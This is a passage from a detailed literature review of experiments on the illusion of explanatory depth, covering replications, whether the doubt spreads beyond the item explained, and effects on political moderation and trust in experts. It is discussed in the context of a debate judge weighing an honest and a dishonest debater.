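The participants were Colombian college students who were not studying history or economics. Each rated their understanding of eight events in Colombian history. A similar group had previously rated four of these events, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla movement, as more desirable to know about than the other four, such as US funding of Plan Colombia.

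Half of the students made these ratings under a heavy load. For two seconds they saw two nonsense syllables and a three-by-three grid with four coloured squares in an irregular pattern. They then had four seconds to rate an event before reproducing the syllables and the pattern. The other students memorised three squares in a line and had no time limit for the rating. Each student then explained one randomly assigned event and rated their understanding of it again.

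Among the 255 students in the analysis, ratings fell by an average of 0.99 points (*d* = 0.66). The drop was about the same for the more desirable events as for the less desirable ones. It was about a third of a point larger under the heavy load, but that difference could well have been chance (*p* = 0.06). Load did not change the effect of desirability.

This was not a strong test of social desirability, because the two sets of events did not differ much in rated desirability (*d* = 0.39, compared with 0.97 in the 2021 study). Still, Gaviria and Corredor could not reproduce their own earlier result, so we shouldn't put much weight on it until someone else reproduces it.

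### Memory and careful thought

In analyses they had not planned, Gaviria and Corredor found that students who did worse on the memory tasks showed larger drops. The correlation was −0.23 in the light-load group and −0.26 in the heavy-load group, so performance accounted for about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in the drops. Gaviria and Corredor then fitted a statistical model in which the heavy load worsened memory performance, worse performance went with a larger illusion, and the load had no other effect on the illusion.

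One possible reason is that people judge whether they can explain an event by starting to put an explanation together from memory. If they are also trying to remember a pattern of squares, they may not get far enough to notice the part they can't explain.

However, the model fits the data poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.23, whereas researchers generally look for a value below about 0.08. The researchers also couldn't assign students at random to do well or badly on the memory tasks. A student who was tired or wasn't trying might do badly on them and also give careless ratings, without either causing the other. Gaviria and Corredor call the analysis correlational and exploratory.

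Another suggested explanation is that students may have mistaken the ease of the memory tasks for ease of understanding. If so, students who found the tasks easy should have given themselves higher first ratings, and those ratings should have dropped more after they tried to explain. But the students who did well on the tasks had smaller drops.

Gaviria and Corredor also gave students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three arithmetic problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the version Zemla and Corral used, one problem says that soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and that the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. It is tempting to answer that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25 cents. The Colombian students' ratings of their own understanding fell about a third of a point less for each additional correct answer. In Zemla and Corral's first experiment, people with higher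 scores rated their understanding lower, but this did not happen in the second experiment, so the evidence that careful thinkers are less prone to overrate themselves is mixed.

Students who had taken courses in Colombian history lowered their ratings of their own understanding by about half a point less than the rest. This seems to contradict the finding that graduates overrate their understanding of their own field. Gaviria and Corredor suggest that the difference is recent practice, since the history students may have recently had to explain similar events, whereas a graduate may remember understanding thermodynamics without having explained it for years.

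### Which causes a mechanism request could remove

Asking people to explain a mechanism would directly correct the mistake of confusing what something is for with how it works. If a judge feels sure they know how cap and trade works because they know its purpose, the request would show them that the question is about something else. But clearer wording can do much of this without making anyone write an explanation. For example, a debater could tell the judge to consider how each step causes the next.

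Asking people to explain a mechanism would also test their understanding in a way they would not have tested it themselves. Fernbach and colleagues hold that people's ratings of their understanding fall because trying to explain makes the complexity of the causal system more apparent. Explanations have no fixed end, though, so people can stop early and feel satisfied. Someone asked how a refrigerator works may describe the pump and the loop of fluid and think the explanation is complete. A more specific question, such as why the fluid absorbs heat inside the cabinet, would require them to explain further.

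Asking a judge to explain a mechanism would show them how little they remember only if they had to answer without seeing the mechanism or looking it up. Even then, the request would not reduce the load on their memory. A judge in a long technical debate already has to keep track of two competing arguments, and writing an explanation would add another task. If Gaviria and Corredor's memory result reflects a real cause, the judge would also need time and a break from the arguments.

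## How much of the drop comes from explaining that particular thing

Most researchers have assumed that when someone tries to explain a zipper and then lowers their rating of how well they understand it, they have found a gap in what they know about zippers. Meyers and colleagues call this assumption the specificity principle. It implies that failing to explain a zipper should leave a person as sure as before that they understand snow.

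The rival account, called the breadth principle, is that failing at one explanation makes people doubt their understanding of many things. People sometimes judge their chances on one task by how they did on a different one, as when a bad maths test makes a student gloomy about English. This happens even though people are usually poor at applying what they learn in one area to another. Learning chess, for instance, does not seem to improve working memory. In a 2020 study from the same laboratory, people gave extra weight to economists' views on trade even when what they had failed to explain was unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

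The 2002 procedure can't distinguish between the two accounts because participants re-rate only the items they have explained, and both accounts predict that those ratings will fall. A study could distinguish them by having participants also re-rate the items they did not explain.

### One explanation, six ratings

Meyers and colleagues tested whether the drop is specific to the thing explained in three preregistered experiments. In the first, 240 online workers in the United States and Canada rated how well they understood a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person explained one of the six and then re-rated them all. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

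If the doubt came from gaps in specific knowledge, it might still spread to similar devices, since someone who gets stuck explaining a sewing machine may suspect they would get stuck on a zipper too. Participants therefore rated how similar each pair of devices was, from 1 to 5. Similarity did not predict how far ratings of understanding fell. But this is weak evidence because the pairs all scored between 3.3 and 4.2, and the question was about general resemblance rather than similarity in how the devices work.

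The second experiment, with 327 people and the same devices, added a control group that copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The paragraph appeared as an image so that nobody could paste it. The third experiment, with 264 people, kept the zipper and the speedometer but replaced the other devices with two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (how immigration affects the US job market and how trade with China affects the average American).

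| Experiment | Items rated | People | First rating | Second rating | Drop | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The one explained | 156 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 2 | The five not explained | 156 | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 172 | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | The one explained | 119 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | The five not explained | 119 | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
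| 3 | All six, after copying text | 145 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In the second experiment, people who had only copied a description of a bedroom also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as people who had explained something. Explaining did add to the drop, but the difference from this control group was clear only for the unexplained items (*p* < .001). For the explained item it was marginal, with a *p* of .046 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. It would be about .09 on the more usual two-tailed test. In the third experiment, the explained item fell only 0.06 points further than the control group's items.

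The drop in people's ratings of how well they understand the thing they just explained, which researchers have studied since 2002, has the weakest support in these experiments. This is partly because each person gave only one such rating, which makes the average less precise.

### Whether unexplained items fall further

Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a zipper lowers people's confidence about helicopters more than their confidence about zippers, although the *d* values in the table seem to show this. Ratings for some items fell further when people explained those items, and ratings for others fell further when people explained something else. In the third experiment, people who explained how speedometers work rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards, while their ratings of everything else fell. The same happened with snow.

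Dividing by the standard deviation to get *d* also exaggerates the difference, because a person's average over five items varies less than their rating of a single item. In the second experiment, the standard deviations were about 1.3 for the unexplained items and 1.8 for the explained one, so the same drop of 0.4 points would give a *d* of 0.30 and 0.22 respectively. The published *d* of 0.44 still looks too high, because the means and standard deviations printed beside it give about 0.33. The raw drop is also 0.44, so someone may have put that figure in the table by mistake.

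Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, directly compared explained and unexplained items. They kept closer to the 2002 procedure, including its training on how to use the scale. Their analysis covered 69 undergraduates, who rated their understanding of twelve household devices. The students then explained six of the devices, re-rating each one straight after explaining it, and finally re-rated the other six. Half the students explained one set of six and half explained the other, so differences between the devices couldn't have produced the result. Going by the published averages, ratings fell by about half a point for explained devices and about 0.9 points for unexplained ones, a statistically significant difference.

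Wilson and Marsh suggest that the students may have overgeneralised from their failures. The order of the tasks could also explain the result. The students re-rated the first explained device after struggling through only one explanation, but they re-rated the unexplained devices after struggling through all six. If each failure adds some general doubt, the last ratings will fall furthest whether or not the student has explained the device.

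The experiments by Meyers and colleagues avoid this problem because each person explained only one thing. But Wilson points out that all six second ratings were on the same page, so people could compare the item they had just explained with the five they had not. Someone who has managed a few sentences about speedometers may feel that they at least know more about those than about sewing machines. Wilson and Marsh avoided this by showing the devices one at a time. Since the two designs have different weaknesses, and ratings fell at least as far for unexplained items as for explained ones in both, it is fairly safe to conclude that the doubt spreads beyond the item explained. It is still unclear whether the doubt is stronger for the unexplained items.

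An earlier set of experiments suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In an unpublished 2015 manuscript, Roeder and Nelson reported that people who explained how a national flat tax might work then claimed to understand less about merit pay for teachers. Their results were mixed on whether people's ratings of how well they understand something fall more after explaining that thing or a different one. Roeder's dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate* (2016), treats the spread of doubt as evidence for a single process that works the same way in every domain. Its first experiment compared separate groups and found a smaller drop for unexplained items than for explained ones, the reverse of Wilson and Marsh's result. Wilson also notes that the results of one later experiment include ratings for a device that its methods section never mentions.

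Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things about as much as explaining something difficult did. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so a sense of failure is unlikely to be the cause. But none of their experiments had a group that explained nothing, so explaining how to boil an egg may have had no more effect than the paragraph about the bedroom.

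### Other reasons for a lower second rating

The drop in the control groups shows that part of the usual before-and-after difference doesn't come from explaining. One possible reason is that people's first answers on self-report scales tend to be higher than their later ones. People who see the same question twice may also wonder why, and decide that their first answer was too generous. Or they may have had longer to think.

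A control group measures the combined effect of these possible causes, but doesn't show which are at work. Subtracting its drop from the explainers' drop gives the effect of explaining. This subtraction isn't possible in studies without a control group, including those that use the standard procedure for devices or Wilson and Marsh's version of it. Wilson argues that the explained items served as the control. That is reasonable for comparing explained with unexplained items, but it doesn't show how much the ratings for either would have fallen anyway.

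Johnson, Murphy and Messer found in 2016 that people lower their ratings of their understanding after reflecting on how well they could explain a device, though by less than after writing an explanation. Meyers and colleagues suspect that much of the drop after reflection came from rating twice. However, Wilson reports that reflecting lowered ratings more for complex devices, such as a vacuum cleaner, than for simple ones, such as Velcro. A general tendency to give lower second ratings would not obviously produce that difference, so reflection itself probably lowers ratings too.

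People may also read the question differently once they have written an explanation. The first experiment was especially prone to this problem because it left out the training with the crossbow. In the later two experiments, the instructions for both ratings told people to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next, from start to finish.

First ratings of the same six devices were about half a point lower with these instructions (around 3.5, compared with 3.99), which suggests that people read the question differently. The comparison is rough because the samples were different. Ratings of the explained device still fell by 0.36 points, almost the same as the 0.39 points in the first experiment. Changed readings of the scale therefore can't account for most of the drop here, although Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that clearer instructions made the drop smaller. Instructions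 also can't remove the problem altogether, because people may not appreciate what a complete causal chain involves until they try to write one.

Regression to the mean can't explain why the explainers' ratings fell further than the control group's, because random assignment should spread accidentally high first ratings evenly between the groups. Regression would also predict a drop that lasts a week, since an accidentally high first rating is no more likely to recur after a week than after ten minutes. So the fact that some of the drop lasted a week, which Wilson also cites against regression, isn't evidence against it.

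Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. After explaining one item and lowering their rating of it, they might have felt obliged to lower their other ratings to match. Meyers and colleagues reply that ratings for speedometers and snow rose after people explained them, while all other ratings fell, and it is hard to think of a guess about the experiment's purpose that would lead to this pattern.

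Finally, the groups differed in size, with 156 explainers and 172 copiers in the second experiment and 119 and 145 in the third. Writing an explanation is harder than copying, so more explainers may have given up, and those who stayed might have been more reflective people who would lower their ratings anyway. Meyers and colleagues raise this worry and answer that the third experiment had a greater imbalance but smaller effects. That is only slightly reassuring, because the third experiment also used different items. A better answer is that the imbalance may be luck. If a coin toss had assigned each person to a group, gaps at least this large would occur about 40 per cent of the time with the second experiment's sample size and about 12 per cent of the time with the third's. Uneven dropout between groups also can't affect the comparison of explained with unexplained items, since the same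 people rated both.

### Why earlier control groups showed no drop

Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that ratings usually did not fall in the control groups of earlier studies. In the second experiment by Fernbach and colleagues, for example, ratings dropped among people who explained a policy's mechanism but not among people who listed reasons for their view of it. If rating something twice were enough to lower the rating, the people who listed reasons should have lowered theirs too, as should the people in the 2002 experiments who re-rated their knowledge of how to cook pasta.

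The earlier studies may have missed the effect because it is small. Meyers and colleagues could clearly detect a drop of 0.19 points because they averaged six ratings per person, which removes much of the noise. Judging by the spread of answers in their second experiment, a study would need about 45 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a drop if everyone re-rated six items, but nearly 290 if everyone re-rated only one.

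The control tasks also differed. Most people can easily list reasons for a political view, and doing it well may keep up their confidence and hide a small decline. Copying a paragraph wouldn't support their confidence in this way. Researchers could test this guess by having people re-rate policies after listing reasons, copying text or doing nothing.

### General doubt and doubt about one thing

If we assume the effects add together, we can use the control group and both kinds of item to split the drop into rough parts. In the second experiment, rating twice accounts for 0.19 points. The unexplained items fell by 0.44, so having explained something else accounts for a further 0.25. The explained item fell by 0.36, which is 0.08 less than the unexplained ones. In the third experiment, the same subtraction gives 0.15 points for rating twice and 0.27 for having explained something else, while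 the explained item fell 0.21 less than the others. The general doubt from having explained something else is about a quarter of a point in both experiments, and on average, explaining a particular thing adds no further doubt about that thing.

People may still learn something about the item they explain. Meyers eventually settled on a two-effects model, in which a failed explanation shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that item and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things. If every explanation failed, ratings of explained items should fall furthest, because both effects would lower them. But some explanations succeed. Someone who explains snow better than they expected may raise their rating of it, and someone who gets stuck may lower it a lot. If the two kinds of people are about equally common, the average will hardly move, even though most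 of them have learned something true about their own knowledge.

The relation between ratings and the quality of explanations fits this reading. In Wilson and Marsh's experiment, as in earlier work from their laboratory, ratings of explained devices fell further after less complete explanations. The quality of the explanations did not significantly predict the fall for unexplained devices, which agrees with Meyers's finding. But Wilson and Marsh could use only each student's average explanation quality to predict this fall, and with 69 students the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no relation or one as strong as they found for explained devices.

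General doubt is poorly suited to correcting one particular mistake. Suppose a judge believes that a helium balloon swings backward in an accelerating car. Trying to explain why may make them less sure that they understand the balloon, but also less sure that they understand air pressure, which the honest debater's argument depends on. If the explanation goes badly, the judge should gain some extra doubt about the balloon itself, though a judge who gives a fluent but mistaken explanation may gain only the general doubt.

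Participants in these experiments rated every item before they explained anything, and Meyers and colleagues caution that the general doubt might not extend to topics people first encounter afterwards. The low ratings that Wilson's students gave to new devices a week later don't settle this, because there were no earlier ratings to compare them with. The students may have understood humidifiers and air conditioners less well than can openers. If the doubt covers only topics people have already encountered, an early request for an explanation would do little to make a judge doubt their grasp of claims that come up later in the debate.

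## Whether lower understanding changes what people believe

Someone who finds they can't explain why a balloon would swing backward may still answer "backward". Most research on whether lower understanding changes beliefs is about political policies, because Fernbach and his co-authors reported in 2013 that explaining a policy makes people's views of it more moderate.

### The original experiments

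Fernbach and colleagues had two reasons to expect lower understanding to change what people believe. People change their attitudes more readily when they are less confident in their knowledge. They also make less extreme judgements when they consider more aspects of something. In a 1982 experiment, people who rated a chocolate-chip cookie on six features, such as chewiness, evaluated it less extremely than people who rated it on two.

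In the first of their own experiments, 198 Americans recruited online rated their understanding of six policies, including cap and trade, a national flat tax and sanctions on Iran. Each person then explained two of the policies step by step and rated their understanding of those two again. Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on the scale from 0 to 3 (*p* = .016). This is the same drop as if 13 in every 100 people had moved one point closer to the middle and the rest had not changed.

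The other 111 people gave their positions only after explaining, so they had no earlier answer that they might feel obliged to tone down after a poor explanation. Their average extremity was 1.19, compared with 1.41 for the first group before explaining. This difference was barely statistically significant.

The second experiment tested whether any hard thinking about a policy would have the same effect. Of the 112 people in the analysis, 47 explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their positions. Explaining lowered both people's understanding and how extreme their positions were. Listing reasons didn't change how extreme their positions were, and it lowered understanding only slightly, mainly among people who couldn't come up with a reason.

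Fernbach and colleagues tested whether extremity fell further among the explainers than among the people who listed reasons. They reported a *p* below .05, but the *F* statistic they printed (3.90, with 1 and 110 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a *p* of about .051. Which side of .05 it falls on hardly matters, but this one borderline result, from a small sample, was the basis for the claim that explaining moderates people and listing reasons doesn't.

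In the third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy or listed reasons for their view of it, and then received a bonus of 20 cents. They could keep it, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Nobody gave money to the side they opposed. Among people who started with the most extreme positions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons. There was no clear difference among people who started with the mildest positions.

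Explaining and listing reasons had different effects on what people did with a very small amount of money, and that is harder to dismiss as politeness than a difference in ratings. But the study had no group that skipped both tasks, so we can't tell whether explaining made people with strong views less willing to donate or listing reasons made them more willing.

### Whether doubt causes the moderation

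According to Fernbach and colleagues, trying to explain a policy makes people uncertain about it, which leads them to express a more moderate view. Their evidence is from the first experiment, where people also rated how certain they were of their positions. People whose understanding fell further were more uncertain (*r* = .31), and more uncertain people held less extreme positions (*r* = −.75).

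They combined these relationships in a mediation analysis. Leaving out constants and noise, it fits two equations:

uncertainty = *a* × (drop in understanding)

extremity = *b* × uncertainty + *c* × (drop in understanding)

The product *ab* estimates how much of the relationship between understanding and extremity passes through uncertainty, and *c* estimates the rest. The product was clearly different from zero, as the proposed path requires.

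However, people rated their certainty only once, after explaining the policy, so the experiment can't show that certainty fell. People near the middle of the scale were probably less certain than people at the ends even before explaining it, since someone who is unsure is unlikely to choose "strongly against". That alone could produce most of the correlation of −.75. The experiment also didn't randomly assign people to have a large or small drop in understanding, so a third characteristic, such as low interest in politics, might make a person hold mild views, feel uncertain about them and easily give up a claim to understanding.

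The cookie experiment also suggests another way that explaining could moderate people's views. A person who traces the effects of a flat tax may think of some consequences they like and some they dislike, and so move toward the middle without losing confidence in their understanding. If this is what happens, moderation depends on what people think of while explaining, and someone who thinks of nothing new would have no reason to move.

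### Attempts to repeat the result

*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. People again reported less understanding after explaining how policies work, but their positions were no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant. For all but one, a small-telescopes analysis indicated that the effect was too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

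In the 2013 experiment, the changes in extremity in the two groups differed by roughly 0.38 standard deviations. With groups of about equal size, a replication with 306 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, and one with 405 people about a 97 per cent chance. Since these replications failed, the true effect, if there is one, is very probably smaller than the original experiment suggested.

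Crawford and Ruscio found that justifying a belief strengthens it, as older research had. This makes it more likely that some of the difference in the original donation experiment came from the people who listed reasons.

*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications and extensions in Hong Kong, with a total of 5,139 people. People took more extreme positions after setting out their understanding of a policy. The issues were more controversial than the original ones, and the city had recently been through a political conflict, so the result may not apply to less contentious subjects. But it does show that explaining a policy does not always moderate people's positions.

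One replication succeeded. In *The moderation effect of Illusion of Explanatory Depth of Knowledge* (Ebrahimi, Hemmatian and Purmohammad, 2022), 100 Iranians rated their understanding of political issues lower and held less extreme beliefs after explaining them. Both effects were stronger for national issues than for international ones, which the researchers had predicted because they expected people to think about national issues more concretely. The published report is a one-page abstract that gives *p*-values but no averages, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the original. The sample is also too small for the study to outweigh the larger ones.

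*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) was mainly about something else, but it provides four more tests. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the economy from 1 to 5, before and after a writing task. Extremity on this scale runs from 0 to 2, and it never fell by more than 0.05 points in the four studies that measured it. The small falls also didn't depend on explaining the issue in question. In one study, people who had explained how recycling works moderated their views on trade with China as much as people who had explained the trade. In another, people who had listed reasons moderated as much as those who had explained the issue. In the last, extremity didn't fall at all, and people who had explained the issue moderated no more than people who had copied out a text.

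Together, the studies suggest that explaining a policy has little or no average effect on people's position on it. The fall in understanding is much easier to reproduce, although part of it also occurs in control groups.

Other attitudes that greater modesty might affect have been just as hard to change. People tend to dislike groups they believe hold different views from their own. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), in *I know that I know nothing*, hoped that discovering the limits of one's own understanding would reduce this dislike. Participants chose the three policies that mattered most to them from a list of ten, then either explained how those policies work or listed reasons for their positions. They also rated 30 social groups, first on how far the groups' views differed from their own and later on how much they disliked the groups, wanted to avoid them and thought them immoral.

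In a first experiment with 296 people, the main prediction failed, but explaining seemed to weaken political moderates' tendency to be more prejudiced against groups whose views differed more from their own. The researchers preregistered this narrower prediction and tested it on 492 more people. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.24 points, whereas listing reasons did not lower them. Among moderates who listed reasons, prejudice on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.26 higher toward a group with the most different views than toward one with the most similar views. Among moderates who explained, it was 0.23 higher, and the difference between these two increases could easily be chance. Among people with strong ideologies, the increase was 0.41 for those who listed reasons and 0.40 for those who explained.

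Of the people assigned to explain policies, 41 per cent quit before the end, compared with 25 per cent of those assigned to list reasons. Many people dislike the explanation task enough to give up their payment. If the people who found it hardest to explain were the most likely to leave, the study lost some of those whose attitudes were most likely to change. The same problem could hide an effect in other online studies.

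### Values and consequences

In 2022, Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, and Marc-Lluís Vives replied to the failed replications. They argued that explaining moderates people's views on issues that they judge by consequences, but not on issues that rest on protected values, which a person refuses to trade off against other things. Someone who thinks that cap and trade is good because it will cut emissions cheaply has a reason to waver if they can't explain how it would do so. Being unable to explain a mechanism gives no such reason to a person who thinks that assisted suicide is murder, because their view never depended on one.

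The distinction is sensible and would explain why positions sometimes don't change, but it explains these particular results less well. Crawford and Ruscio's experiments closely replicated the original ones, so for the distinction to explain their results, people would presumably have had to judge issues such as cap and trade more by values than they did in 2013. That is possible, given how American politics has changed, but it needs its own evidence. The distinction also predicts no change for issues based on values, whereas views in Hong Kong became more extreme.

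Yılmaz (2021), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, tested a similar idea on students in Turkey. In a pilot study, 69 students rated how much their opinions on 23 issues rested on moral convictions. Yılmaz picked four issues with high ratings, including a ban on abortion and support for Syrian refugees, and four with low ratings, including daylight saving time and the central bank's interest rate. If values are what prevent moderation, explaining should moderate views on daylight saving time more than listing reasons does. It did not reliably do so in either of two experiments, with 241 and 250 people.

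The first of these experiments isn't strong evidence against a small effect, though. On the issues with low moral ratings, average extremity fell by 0.10 points among the 102 students who explained and rose by 0.01 among the 139 who listed reasons. Given the spread of answers, the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from a rise of about 0.06 points to a fall of about 0.28. That range includes both zero and the fall of 0.13 in the 2013 experiment.

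On the same issues, students whose ratings of their own understanding fell further also tended to moderate their views more (*r* = .33). Fernbach and colleagues had found almost the same correlation in their second experiment. So for a minority of people, losing a sense of understanding may accompany a move toward the middle. Alternatively, some people may give lower and milder answers to everything the second time because they are tired of the questions.

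Yılmaz also asked Sloman about some of his studies on values and learned that the results were mixed. In the first, people's understanding fell and their views became less extreme on issues judged by consequences but not on issues based on values, as the theory predicts. In the second, understanding fell for the issues based on values but not for the others. In the third, people's views on the issues judged by consequences became more extreme. The theory may still be right, but its own proponent found the predicted pattern in only one of three studies, which is too little evidence to base a debate protocol on.

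A more basic problem with experiments on mechanism requests is that many people don't explain a mechanism when asked. In Yılmaz's first experiment, 40 of the 102 students in the explaining group didn't give a mechanism for any of their four issues. In the fourth study by Meyers and colleagues, a rater who didn't know the hypothesis judged that 48 per cent of the people asked how an issue works had tried to explain how, while 38 per cent had written about why they held their view. The figures were similar among people asked for their reasons, at 43 and 42 per cent. Experiments that compare the two instructions may therefore be comparing groups that wrote much the same things.

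Yılmaz repeated the analyses without the 40 students who gave no mechanism, and the results still did not support the hypotheses. This makes it less likely that the instructions were the only problem, although only 62 people remained in the explaining group. A debater would have an advantage over a questionnaire because they could notice when a judge gave a reason instead of a mechanism and ask again.

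### Weight given to experts

Even if the original result were right and carried over to factual questions, it would not change many verdicts. In the first experiment of 2013, people's positions moved about 9 per cent of the way to neutral. If the judge who begins at 80 per cent for "backward" moved 9 per cent of the way to 50 per cent, their confidence would drop to about 77 per cent. Belief bias reduces the honest debater's argument from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3, so the argument would then take the judge to 47 per cent for "forward" instead of 43, and the dishonest debater would still win.

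A change in how the judge weighs that argument would have a much larger effect. If the judge gave it the full factor of 6, they would reach 60 per cent for "forward" even without any initial loss of confidence. Asking people to explain a mechanism could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't immediately change their beliefs, provided it made them more receptive to what they heard next.

Meyers and colleagues studied one form of this receptiveness in 2020. People rated their agreement with a statement such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off", saw how 100 people with varied political views had supposedly answered, and then rated the statement again. The researchers told some participants that the 100 people were economists and others that they were members of the public, but showed both groups the same answers. Those answers came from a real panel of economists, all of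 whom agreed with the statement about China. The table gives the average shift toward the displayed answers, calculated from the published averages.

| Study | Writing task beforehand | Shift toward economists | Shift toward public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trade with China | None | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1, gold standard | None | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Explain the trade | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
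| 3 | Explain the trade | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Explain recycling | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Explain the issue | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4 | List reasons | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4 | Explain a helicopter | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Explain the issue | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Copy a text | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

People shifted significantly more toward the economists than toward the public in the second, third and fourth studies, but not in the first. Meyers and colleagues concluded that failing to explain something gives people a general feeling of ignorance, which makes them more aware that experts know things they don't.

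The table supports a weaker conclusion. On average, people gave the economists about 0.19 points of extra weight after explaining a mechanism and about 0.12 points when they had explained nothing, a very small difference. Only the fifth study randomly assigned people to explain an issue or to do a task that shouldn't expose any ignorance. In that study, the explainers did not favour the economists significantly more than the people who had copied a text.

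Meyers and colleagues then pooled all five studies and found a clear effect of explaining (*p* = .002). But this analysis mostly compares people from different studies, who may have differed in other ways. The pooled control group also seems to include each person from the first study twice, once for each issue they rated. The researchers urged caution about an earlier comparison across their studies because they had not registered those studies in advance.

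If the effect is real, it would help an honest debater only in some debates. The participants saw how many people in a named group held a view, but no arguments, and the group happened to be more knowledgeable. In a debate, a judge who feels ignorant and looks for an expert may find that both debaters sound like experts.

In an MIT thesis, Humiston (2023) tested receptiveness to arguments more directly. Humiston hypothesized that a persuasive argument about a policy would have more impact on people who had first failed to explain the policy, but concluded instead that revealing the illusion can hinder persuasion. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what happens in a debate.

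### Factual claims

If values keep people's views on policies from changing, then beliefs about physical mechanisms should be easier to change. Few people have protected values about helium balloons, for example, and political parties don't take positions on them. A debate judge also usually has less at stake than a voter.

But a factual belief can also rest on things other than a sense of understanding, as with the person who trusts aspirin because it has worked for them. If the judge in the balloon debate says "backward" only because they feel they can see why it would happen, losing that feeling should leave them with little reason for the answer. If they also remember reading about a similar case, or think one debater seems more trustworthy, their confidence may hardly change. So we should expect a mechanism request to affect confidence most when the judge's answer depends on a mechanism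 they believe they know, though existing studies do not test this prediction well.

The statements about the economy come fairly close. Meyers and colleagues call people's agreement with them "normative beliefs", but whether trade with China makes most Americans better off is largely a question of fact. Trying to explain the trade statement barely changed how extreme people's answers were. Before writing anything, people already leaned toward the economists' answer on average, at about 3.45 on a scale where 3 means uncertain, so moving toward the middle would have taken them further from the experts. In the second study, the average after explaining was about 3.2, although only half the participants had given an earlier rating. In the third, where everyone gave both ratings, the average fell by 0.04.

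There is evidence that misplaced confidence and false beliefs occur together on contested scientific questions. In research from 2019, the most extreme opponents of genetically modified foods knew the least about the science but thought they knew the most. Yılmaz points out that nobody in that research had to explain genetic modification. The findings therefore don't show whether those opponents would have changed their minds after discovering how little they could explain.

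People who believe conspiracy theories may also feel that they understand something they have got wrong. Marsh and Vitriol (2018), in *Explanation Hubris and Conspiracy Theories*, surveyed Americans about the 2016 presidential election three weeks before the vote and again in the week after it. Both times, participants answered eight questions about whether the election was legitimate, such as whether it was "rigged" and whether officials would count the votes accurately. In the second survey, they also rated their understanding of how the election had been decided, before and after explaining it.

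The analysis covered 210 people who had voted for one of the two main candidates. Their average rating of their own understanding dropped from about 5.1 to 3.4 on the 7-point scale, more than four times the drop in the first policy experiment of 2013. People whose ratings were still high after explaining had become more inclined to think the election illegitimate. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible rating of understanding was associated with an increase in perceived illegitimacy of about 17 per cent of the scale. This relationship held only for people who had voted for Hillary Clinton, the losing candidate.

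Everyone in the analysis explained the election, so there is no comparison group to show whether explaining it made people less suspicious when it lowered their rating of their own understanding. The election result also came between the two surveys, and for Clinton voters that was surely a bigger event than writing a paragraph. Suspicion could also have kept some people's ratings from falling, since someone convinced that a few powerful people fixed the result can easily write down a simple causal story and has no reason to lower their rating.

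In another 2018 paper, Vitriol and Marsh reported a related pattern for conspiracy theories in general, including the claim that the US military recovered an alien spacecraft at Roswell in 1947 and covered it up. People who still thought they understood political policies well after trying to explain them were more likely to believe such theories, even after the researchers controlled for political knowledge, trust in government and party. People who remained confident about household devices were not more likely to believe them, which suggests that believers don't simply refuse to lower any rating. Like the election study, though, this study concerns which people hold a belief, and a debater would need to know whether explaining changes it.

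None of these studies measured confidence in a false answer. To do that, researchers would ask people how likely it is that the balloon swings backward. Half would then explain what would push it that way while the other half copied out a text, and everyone would answer the first question again. The researchers would also need questions on which the popular answer is correct, because if explaining lowered confidence in true and false answers alike, it would make people more cautious but not more accurate.

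## When an explanation raises confidence instead

Explaining a false answer could also make someone more confident in it. In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross and three colleagues had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The readers knew the event was hypothetical, but according to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), they still thought afterwards that the patient was more likely to do it.

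### Explaining something that might be true

Researchers have since found the same effect for elections, sports results and theories about personality. It also applies to people's own prospects. People who explained how they might succeed at a set of anagrams then thought they were more likely to succeed.

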